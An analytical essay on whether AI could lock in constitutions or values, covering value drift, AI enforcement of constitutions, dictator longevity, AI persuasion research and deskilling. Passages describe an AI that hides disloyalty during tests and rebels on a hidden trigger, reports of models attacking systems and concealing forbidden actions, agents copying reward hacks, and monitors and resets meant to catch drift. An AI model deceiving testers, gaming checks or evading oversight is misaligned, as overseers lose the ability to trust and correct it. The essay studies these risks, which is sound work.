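People who write constitutions have so far had to put their intentions in writing, which leaves a lot out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. With AGI, founders could store a mind instead. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, if anybody learns to make one, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about how their principles apply to odd cases. Later officials could start it up and ask it about new problems.

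A stored mind would be a very large file, and computers sometimes get a digit wrong. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use whatever most of them contain. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of having a particular digit wrong, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are. The chance of exactly two errors is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance of three is 0.01³, for a total of about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001 percent. Two more copies reduce it by a further factor of about 30.

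Engineers already have error-correcting codes, which protect data with much less extra storage than whole copies need. A similar method protects calculations by having several machines perform each step and passing the most common answer to the next step. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one with a million.

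These methods depend on errors being independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in a data centre, but the institution could guard against that by keeping copies all over the world. A fault in the original is much harder to deal with, because every copy has it. For example, the founders might tell their AI to protect free elections but never make clear that an election is not free if the government has jailed the opposition. A thousand copies would then all approve the same rigged election, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

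Even a small fault shared by all copies limits how much copying can reduce errors. If such a fault caused a tenth of the 1 percent error rate, five copies would still be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. That is a hundred times more often than if all the errors were independent, and adding more copies would hardly help. Error correction would also preserve the founders' mistakes as reliably as everything else.

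### Keeping the AI loyal

An AI that governed a country would have to keep learning about new laws, new technologies and the people it dealt with, so it could not stay exactly as its founders left it. Human values change with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. Developers might be able to shield an AI from some of these influences, but it would still need to learn. If its goals were in a separate part of the program, learning might not change them. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too.

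The meaning of the words in a goal can also shift. An AI ordered to protect "citizens" might one day have to decide whether digital copies of people count. Its goals could therefore change even if its memory contained no errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this *value drift*, an unintended change in goals over time.

To avoid relying on an AI that may have drifted, the institution could keep the founders' AI in storage and start a fresh copy for each important decision. The copy would know nothing about the present, so somebody would have to brief it, and the briefing could sway it. To check for this, the institution could start many copies and give each one the same facts and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed, the answer would depend on the briefing as well as the constitution.

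The institution could reset AI systems that did routine work to an earlier, tested state every day. AI systems that did research or other work requiring long experience could not be reset this way, so copies that had seen much less of the material would supervise them and approve each new design. The supervisors might not understand all of the work, but they could block anything that looked dangerous. The institution could also keep testing its systems in simulated emergencies, such as an invitation to join a coup.

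A disloyal AI might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Finnveden and colleagues think testers at least as clever as the AI would notice any clue that gave the test away, and could remove it. They admit this would not always work, because some situations are easy to recognise but very hard to fake. For instance, an AI might wait to rebel until it saw the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which the testers could not calculate. The institution could supervise the AI closely whenever it met something the testers could not have produced, or inspect its internal workings for signs of such a plan.

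Majority voting could help here too. If many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judged a case independently, the vote would cancel out random drift, but not drift they all shared, such as that caused by a persuasive new argument they had all read.

As a last resort, the institution could limit the ideas and situations its AI systems encounter. If some argument regularly made them doubt the constitution, it could use weaker systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could also end all research in philosophy, or halt technological change so that unfamiliar cases never came up. Finnveden and colleagues think that, with all these options, an institution could probably eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to.

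Drift and learning can look the same. Suppose slaveholders had stored an eighteenth-century mind so that copies of it could interpret their constitution, and later officials briefed some of the copies on the case against slavery. The copies that found the case convincing would disagree with the less informed ones. The institution would treat this disagreement as a warning sign of drift and reset them. A society that relied on this system could not discover that its founders had been wrong, however good the evidence was.

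### Stopping everyone else

A dominant institution run by AI would not face most of the threats that ended past regimes, such as foreign rivals and the deaths of leaders. It is unclear how much difference those deaths made. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

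A dominant institution could also afford to watch people closely. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using one AI to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost around seven times the world's total output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold each decade. If it fell tenfold per decade for twenty years, watching everybody would cost about $7 trillion a year, assuming there were enough chips.

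Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Ord puts the risk of natural catastrophes ending civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI systems running on nuclear power could keep operating even if dust from an asteroid impact blocked out the sun for years.

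Some limits would remain. An alien civilisation might be stronger, though the models Finnveden and colleagues cite suggest that humanity would not meet one for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out, and some unknown physical event might affect the whole universe. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about hacking, since an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere at once. Apart from hacking, these limits would not help people who wanted to change a bad constitution within their lifetimes.

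Stopping revolutions does not have to mean stopping reform, because the founders could tell the institution to let people change the system by voting.

### An AI constitutional court

MacAskill turns this argument into a series of steps in his essay for Forethought. A dominant power would first align an AGI with the goal of enforcing a particular constitution. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police AI obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. Finally, it would regularly reload the original to check that the enforcing systems had not changed their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

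An AI that always interpreted the Constitution as its drafters would have might have prevented some important reforms. The Supreme Court based its 1954 ruling against segregated schools on the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection. The Congress that proposed the amendment in 1866 had left the schools in Washington, D.C. segregated, so its members would quite possibly have disagreed with the ruling. Americans have formally amended their Constitution only 27 times, and much of the other change has come from judges reinterpreting the existing text. Under such an AI, people would have to make all those changes by amendment.

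They would also lose the usual remedy for a constitution that is too hard to amend, which is to replace it. Constitutions tend to be short-lived partly because of coups, but also because countries get rid of bad rules. In 1958, for example, France replaced a constitution under which it had gone through more than twenty governments in twelve years. Under MacAskill's recipe, a convention could still meet and the public could approve its work, but every police and military AI would keep enforcing the old text. Founders could avoid this by telling the AI to accept a new constitution that voters had approved in a fair referendum, but they would then have to define a fair referendum well enough for the definition to last.

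MacAskill thinks a country could lock in its own constitution without first dominating the world, and that this might last if the country later became dominant or kept its share of world power. Rival states could also bind each other with a treaty. Each would need to confirm that all the others' military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. To do that, inspectors would have to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can do reliably yet.

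States might want such a treaty because ordinary promises between them are hard to enforce. Imagine two countries that both claim land worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of its value, and the winner would take the rest. The first country has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so it can expect 56 from fighting, while the second can expect 24. Both would do better to divide the land 60–40. But the second country is growing faster, and in ten years it will be the one with a 70 percent chance of winning. It could then demand at least 56, leaving the first country with no more than 44. If the first country cares mainly about the long run, it should attack now.

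If the armies on both sides were AI systems that would refuse to break the treaty, the 60–40 division would hold and neither country would have a reason to fight. But people in the second country could never renegotiate, even if their grandparents had signed a bad deal. An expiry date would not solve this, because the first country would expect to lose out when the treaty expired and would have the same reason to attack before then.

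### Would anyone build it?

Goldstein and Salib object that no dominant institution has ever existed. They think whether AI could preserve a set of values matters less than how any institution would gain the power to impose them. Liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to prevent this, and the groups in them would have little reason to give up these protections. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could agree on a compromise and have AI enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that people in liberal societies can already bind themselves with contracts and laws that last for different lengths of time, and they see no clear reason why anyone would want a much stronger commitment.

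This is persuasive about a single democracy, where courts already enforce most agreements, but much less so about rival states, which no court can force to comply. The absence of dominant institutions in the past is also fairly weak evidence, because a world government has been technically possible for only a short time. And a country could become dominant without anyone voting for it. MacAskill thinks that if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead over other countries could soon become decisive. The separation of powers within the leading country would do little to protect other countries.

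The founders also would not have to agree on everything at the start. An AI that at first enforced only a ban on engineered plagues could take on more rules later, just as a leader could extend ten years in power to thirty. Goldstein and Salib are right that a plural society would probably reject permanent rule by AI if somebody proposed it openly. They say less about a society that reaches it through a series of popular safety measures.

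Another objection, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, is that institutions that think hard enough about philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they began with. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. If so, people could lock in any of a wide range of values only in an institution that refused to pursue some questions.

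Convergence would be good for societies that stay open to argument, but it would give founders who wanted their own values to last forever a stronger reason to ban philosophy. A dominant institution could do so without fear of a better-informed rival. Finnveden and colleagues also say that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could not change if they later changed their minds. That reluctance might protect a society in which many people had to agree, but it would help less if the decision were made by one ruler who was sure of being right.

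### Could anyone trust an AI to do this?

Nobody could follow MacAskill's recipe today, because the first step is to align an AGI with the constitution. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of the group that studies how AI works internally at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. He adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This would be a serious weakness in an AI that had to apply a constitution to situations the founders never imagined.

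Checking an AI's loyalty is getting harder in some ways. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves supervisors with less to read. OpenAI has reported a similar change in its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Finnveden and colleagues' plan to keep retesting AI systems would work badly if the systems could tell when they were being tested.

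Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is currently low. The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An AI that could run a country would be far more capable, so the main reason for reassurance would no longer apply.

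AI systems can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty automatic test. They could report the fault or cheat to pass the test, which their instructions forbade. According to *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (Newsroom America, 2026), only 4 percent of agents cheated after seeing only honest work, compared with 94 percent after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

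These results show how easily a majority vote can fail. If five judges each make a mistake 4 percent of the time and decide independently, the majority is wrong about 0.06 percent of the time. If they instead decide in turn, and each of the other four has a 94 percent chance of repeating a mistake by the first, the majority is wrong about 4 percent of the time, no better than a single judge. Separate voting would avoid this, but Finnveden and colleagues also want copies of the original AI to discuss hard cases with each other. Courts also rely on past decisions, and a file of precedents is much like the shared record through which cheating spread between Vaid's agents.

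Resetting the agents might help, since the experiments did not permanently change the models. But a fresh copy would still need a briefing, which might include the bad precedent. In Vaid's study, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. Some models did much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, according to Newsroom America, and warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in larger groups.

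All this is good evidence against giving today's AI a constitution to enforce, but much weaker evidence that nobody could ever build an AI fit for the job. Companies now release new models every few months under heavy competition, while a dominant institution could spend a century on one system and ban all its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues note that such an institution would need only human-level AI, and could check it with methods far too slow or expensive for a company.

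Some alignment problems are already becoming easier to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods the AI systems found also worked on models more than four times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers could already measure these faults, whereas no test can directly measure whether an AI will still be loyal in 500 years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, similarly considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones.

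The founders would also need to know that they had succeeded. Suppose they ran simulations covering 10,000 years of government and the AI never betrayed the constitution. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95 percent confident that the risk of betrayal was below about 3 in 10,000 per year. At that rate, the AI would have a 74 percent chance of staying loyal for 1,000 years, but only a 5 percent chance of doing so for 10,000. To be 95 percent confident that the AI had at least an even chance of staying loyal for a million years, they would need more than four million simulated years without a betrayal. They could run many simulations at once, but only of the kinds of situation the testers had thought of.

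Founders in a hurry might not wait for such evidence. A government that feared a coup or a war could put an AI in charge of its constitution after a few months of testing, and might find out too late that the AI understood the constitution differently than the founders did. Its citizens also couldn't count on random drift in the AI's goals to free them, because drift could weaken the right to vote as easily as it could weaken a bad rule, without anyone having chosen either change.

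## Would people still change their minds?

Reform has usually depended more on people changing their minds than on chance. Many Americans who had supported Prohibition came to think it was a mistake, and other reforms had to wait until younger people with different views replaced their elders. Technology could interfere with both processes. Rulers and voters might live much longer, parents and AI developers might choose what their successors believe, and adults might learn to make their own beliefs permanent. All of this is somewhat speculative, but AI that can change people's opinions already exists, and researchers have measured how well it works.

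### Would a dictator who never aged rule forever?

Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, and in both countries the worst repression eased soon afterwards. Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), argues that this happened because new leaders took over, not because the systems had become unworkable. Both regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks that if medicine had kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition, they would probably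 still be in power.

Anders Sandberg is less worried. In a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explains his estimate that without ageing the average dictator would rule for four more years, on top of an average of about 12. He used databases of past political leaders to measure how much age raises a ruler's chance of losing power, then removed that effect. Relatively few dictators died at home in bed. Most lost power to the people around them, who would be just as ambitious without ageing.

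Both could be right, because we can learn little from an average about the few rulers who last longest. If eternal youth gave 98 out of 100 dictators no extra time in power and the other two an extra 200 years each, the average would rise by four years.

Sandberg's estimate also assumes that dictators will keep facing the same dangers as in the past. If the risks stay the same from year to year, his figures imply about a 2 percent yearly chance of losing power through ageing and a 6 percent chance of losing it in other ways. If loyal AI soldiers and police cut the 6 percent to 0.1 percent, a ruler who aged would last about 46 years on average, and one who didn't would last 1,000. Ending ageing would therefore make little difference to how long dictators rule unless their other risks also fell sharply.

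A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when rulers left in other ways, such as through coups. This doesn't refute Caplan, because the Soviet and Chinese parties also stayed in power after their leaders died but changed their policies, and a count of surviving regimes doesn't measure policy change.

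The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55 because elections keep replacing them. The explanations he considers include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

Nobody can yet stop human ageing. Sandberg said in 2018 that treatments aimed at its basic causes were starting to work well in the laboratory but would take a long time to reach patients. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, expects AGI to speed this up, but he also describes an alternative that needs no medical breakthrough. In his example, Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, then put a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the police and army. The copies would have to keep his goals, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

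### Does society change one funeral at a time?

Longer lives could slow reform in democracies too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas usually win because their opponents die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. Sandberg calls the evidence on science mixed. Established scientists accepted some new theories, but others seem to have spread only after a new generation took over.

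Attitudes can change faster than generations do. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. On rough population figures, deaths and new adults could have produced the whole rise only if nearly everyone who died had been an opponent and nearly every new adult a supporter. Many people must therefore have changed their minds. But a shift that took sixty years could have happened entirely because older people died and younger people with different views replaced them, and the total change alone would not show whether it had.

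If new voters replace 2 percent of the electorate each year, half the electorate is new after about 34 years. If people lived ten times as long and new voters replaced only 0.2 percent a year, it would take about 346 years. Reforms that have to wait for their opponents to die would then take centuries, though reforms that depend on persuading people might go ahead as usual.

Sandberg sees little sign that countries with older populations, such as those in northern Europe, are more rigid. This is only mildly reassuring, since people there still die in their eighties. He expects a bigger problem in institutions such as universities, where professors who never aged could keep their posts indefinitely while getting better at academic intrigue. He proposes term limits, perhaps of a century per job. These would work for professors and presidents, but a democracy could hardly limit how long people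 can vote.

### Children and machines made to agree

New generations help reform only if they are free to disagree with their elders. Goldstein and Salib point out that parents today have little control over their children's detailed political views. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. He thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too.

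People could stop changing their minds even without a dictator. If parents in 1900 had been able to design their children's values, many would have chosen respectable ones, including the view that women should not vote. They would have acted out of love, and their grandchildren might have had the same values and made the same choice. MacAskill worries that moral progress may require new minds that nobody has pushed too hard towards the opinions of the day.

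Dictators would have more specific uses for the technology. Caplan thinks surveillance did little to make totalitarian regimes last longer, because secret doubters inside the ruling party were the main threat to them. Brain scans might expose such people, drugs might make them docile, and genetic tests might keep them out of the party. At the extreme, a state could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. Caplan notes that such a regime might be less violent than Stalin's, since people would want to do what it asked.

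Designing people's politics is a distant prospect. Political views are partly genetic, but many genes probably contribute a little each, and upbringing and events matter as well, so a government that selected embryos for loyalty would get unreliable results. Designing AI is much closer. Developers already train models to have particular values, although Lindsey's account of Anthropic's work suggests that the training often fails to carry over to new situations. The effect on reform depends on what AI systems are allowed to do. A million identical chatbots that answer cooking questions would not obstruct reform, but if they could vote, or if they taught most children, their makers' opinions would be very hard to dislodge.

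Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could require some random variation in ideology whenever an AI reproduces, or require every new AI to hold basic liberal values. Random variation would preserve some disagreement. Requiring liberal values would protect argument only if those values included a willingness to reconsider them, and a legislature would have to decide which values counted as basic.

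### Making a belief permanent

People might also choose to make their own beliefs permanent. At present they can change their beliefs only by clumsy means, such as finding new friends or reading different newspapers. MacAskill thinks people may one day be able to edit their beliefs precisely, and that some would use this to stop themselves from ever doubting a belief. A religious believer might do it out of devotion, and a party member to prove his loyalty. Ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves permanently unable to sympathise with views their community finds abhorrent.

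Complete certainty differs from strong conviction because no evidence can reduce it. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of a doctrine, then sees evidence that would be 1,000 times more likely if the doctrine were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, her confidence should fall to about 9 percent. If she had made herself 100 percent sure, the formula would leave her at 100 percent whatever she saw, even if she still listened politely to critics.

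The choice could also be lasting. Someone who makes himself want to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to, has no reason to reverse the change later. The practice could spread through loyalty tests. If two candidates want to lead a party and one has made his support for it permanent, the other may look half-hearted unless she does the same.

Directly editing people's minds is the most speculative of these technologies. It would be easiest with digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, because editing them would mean editing files. But nobody has created a digital person, and researchers would also need to know which parts of the files to change. Editing the minds of biological people would require a far more detailed understanding of the brain than anyone has. The technology would do the most damage if the people who used it also held power for a very long time.

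### How far can AI move opinion today?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, in which 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked with the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved nearly 12 points further than a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

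Much of the effect had faded at a follow-up one month later, but 36 to 42 percent of it remained. That is a lot for nine minutes of conversation, and a chatbot that people use every day could repeat the argument.

The results are somewhat reassuring for people who fear that whoever owns the biggest AI will control public opinion. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised a small free model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, by adding a second system that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. If small groups can build persuasive AI systems, a government will find it harder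 to monopolise them, but anyone who wants to limit their number will also find that harder.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Emphasizing facts added more. Models told to focus on information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes.

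People do respond to what look like reasons, which is encouraging for reform. The experiments can't show how they would respond in a real campaign, where they would hear from the other side and could end the conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gets a little closer by testing newer models directly against real campaign advertisements, and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to them. Earlier research had mostly taken its estimates of advertisements' effects from older experiments.

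### Why a government might want a divided public

If persuasion becomes cheap, governments may start to treat public opinion as something they can choose. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models that choice. In the model, an elite prefers one of two policies, and which one it prefers changes with circumstances. It needs majority support to act, and it can pay to shift public opinion, though large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

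In an invented example, 70 percent of the public supports policy A. Moving opinion costs the square of the number of points moved, and getting the policy it wants is worth 625 a year to the government. The government wants A this year, so it could do nothing now. But there is an even chance that it will want B next year, and it would then have to move opinion by 20 points at a cost of 400, so the expected cost of waiting is 200. If it instead moves opinion 10 points towards B now, it pays 100 and still gets A, which 60 percent support. Next year it would have only 10 points left to move, at an expected cost of 50. The total is 150, so the government saves money by dividing opinion before it needs to.

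In Kunievsky's model, a single elite never pushes public opinion away from an even split, and it pushes opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper, because an evenly divided public is the easiest to swing.

This changes when two parties with opposite aims take turns in office. Suppose each considers only the value of winning once, and a party that wants B will spend at most 625, enough to shift support by 25 points. If the party in office spends 36 to raise support for A from 70 to 76 percent, its rival would need a 26-point shift to reach an even split. That would require spending 676, so the rival will give up. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. They give a party a reason to seek broad agreement, since doing so can shut its rival out.

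But cheaper persuasion also helps the rival. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the rival could afford to move opinion by 50 points, and even unanimous support for A would not be safe. In the full model, better persuasion technology can make the public more or less divided, depending on where opinion starts and how much it costs to move.

The model leaves out a good deal. Opinion moves only when an elite pays to move it, so citizens never think of an objection themselves or hear one from a neighbour. The elites aren't necessarily selfish, since the model also fits a government trying to persuade people of something true. But it does give a reason to be suspicious of consensus, because pollsters would get the same answers from a public that agrees because it has heard all the arguments as from one that agrees because the last government spent heavily.

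### When people and chatbots learn from each other

Beliefs could also narrow without anyone intending it. Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly learn from language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) investigates whether this loop could leave a whole population confident in something false. In its mathematical model, the danger comes from the loop combined with too much trust in the AI.

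People can become overconfident when an AI model repeats their own evidence back to them. Suppose someone who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false sees one weak piece of evidence, which is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She should now be 60 percent confident in the claim. She writes about it, a model learns from her and others like her, and she later takes the model's answer as independent confirmation. If she counts the same evidence ten times in this way, her confidence rises to about 98 percent, although nobody has learned anything new.

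In the paper's simulations, the range of views shrank well before beliefs became fixed, so a society might get some warning. The researchers looked for a similar narrowing in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The variety of concepts in those conversations fell around the release of new model versions, which they say partially supports the hypothesis.

This evidence suggests lock-in but does not establish it. A new version may attract different users or change what people use the chatbot for, and either could reduce the variety of concepts. People can also discuss fewer ideas with a chatbot without believing anything false. A stronger test would follow the same people over time and compare their beliefs with those of similar people who rarely use AI.

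### Can people afford to avoid argument?

MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they want. Goldstein and Salib reply that people who avoid argument also give up the chance to spread their views. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his ideas pure may die without passing them on. If he goes out to preach instead, he can win followers, but the people he talks to might change his mind. Over time, the views that survive should mostly be ones that people have had to defend.

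They also argue that liberal institutions force people with different values to deal with each other if they want to get anything done. The campaign to repeal Prohibition is a good example, because its supporters could not get three-quarters of the states to ratify repeal without winning over people who had favoured the ban.

Goldstein and Salib say the argument holds only if open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. AI could help. Facts persuaded people best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so an accurate AI should be able to talk people out of false beliefs, just as an inaccurate one could talk people into them. But a dishonest persuader can add made-up facts to the real ones, so accurate AI will have the advantage only if people can tell which kind they are talking to.

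The argument from competition also depends on groups needing something from outsiders. The visionary in the desert would do much better with advanced AI, which could grow his food and defend his land. If he stopped ageing, his ideas would not die with him, and if he could design his followers, he would not need to win converts. Isolation has usually made closed societies fall behind in science, but AI systems could do the science while the people heard nothing that might unsettle them. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if AI systems were equally capable whatever goals they served, societies with bad values would lose most of their disadvantage.

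A world dictator would have even less need to argue. MacAskill points out that nobody could make him justify his views, and that he would never have to encounter an opposing one. But Goldstein and Salib's reply holds up well while groups share a government and need each other's votes. It is much weaker for groups that can leave, or that can defend themselves so easily that they need no allies.

They also doubt that much depends on moral progress, since markets can make selfish people better off without improving their morals. This is true of people who have money and the freedom to spend it. Slaves had neither, and the cotton market worked efficiently without accounting for what they wanted. Slavery ended partly because people who profited from it, or had never thought about it, had to listen to people who thought it was wrong.

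## Could a society still change systems it relies on?

After people change their minds and win a vote, somebody still has to carry out the decision. Repealing Prohibition was easy in this respect because police and courts mostly had to stop enforcing it. Replacing a system that pays millions of people is much harder. A society might agree that such a system is bad and lawfully decide to change it, but have nobody who is able to do so.

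People may be unable to change a system they rely on because they have lost the skill or knowledge to run things any other way. They may know how to, but be unable to cope with the interruption while they switch. Or the system may work so fast that its decisions cause harm before a legislature or court can respond. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Trained staff are little help if pensions have to stop while they take over, and even a perfect spare system wouldn't restore a home that a family had already lost to a wrong decision.

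### A benefits agency run by AI

In an invented example, an agency decides 3 million benefit claims a year. It once employed 6,000 caseworkers, who each decided about 500 claims a year and cost $80,000, for a total of $480 million. Now AI decides who is eligible, hears the appeals and keeps the records for $30 million a year. A new government has just won an election on a promise to change how the agency works.

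If the government only wants to change the policy, for example by letting parents deduct childcare costs from their income, AI may make this easier. The government doesn't have to retrain 6,000 people, and every office can apply the new rule on the same day. But it needs people who know the benefit rules well enough to tell whether the AI is applying the new one as intended. Twenty specialists could check 8,000 claims in two months for less than $300,000 in wages. Without them, the government would have to trust the supplier's account of how the AI applies the rule.

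To change supplier, the government needs records that another company's system can read, the legal right to hand them over, and an account of how the present AI treats cases that the written rules don't settle. Running both systems side by side for a year would also be wise, at an extra cost of $30 million. If the systems agreed on 98 percent of claims, people would still have to decide which was right on the other 60,000. At two hours per claim, that would take about 75 people a year and cost another $6 million.

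Returning to human decisions would cost $450 million a year more than using the AI, but the shortage of caseworkers might be a bigger obstacle. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train five recruits a year, who can then train others. If the agency has kept 200 caseworkers, it will have 1,200 after one year and 7,200 after two. If it has kept 20, it will have only 4,320 after three years, when a government with a four-year term will be close to the next election. If it has kept none, somebody will have to relearn the job from the law and the old files.

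### Do people lose the skills they leave to AI?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their centres introduced AI that flags such growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of procedures done without AI before the introduction, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the patients in the two periods differed and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

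A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points.

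Experiments on learning give more consistent results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some of their 1,222 participants an AI assistant, then took it away without warning. After 10 to 15 minutes, people who had used AI on fractions solved 57 percent of the remaining problems on their own, compared with 74 percent for those who never had it. That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. When they fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent. People who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused their lower scores.

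*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI ended up worse at understanding code and finding faults in it, skills that someone taking over an old system would need. Margondai and colleagues likewise report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

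Older tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They leave open whether AI will be different, since it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

The closest real case to the benefits agency is a firm that stopped using software that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, the record of what a company's buildings and equipment are worth. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) found that the loss of skill stayed hidden until the software was gone. Staff then struggled to do the work by hand, which disrupted clients' business, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). The firm did find ways to recover. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) warns that both workers and managers can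 fail to notice such a loss.

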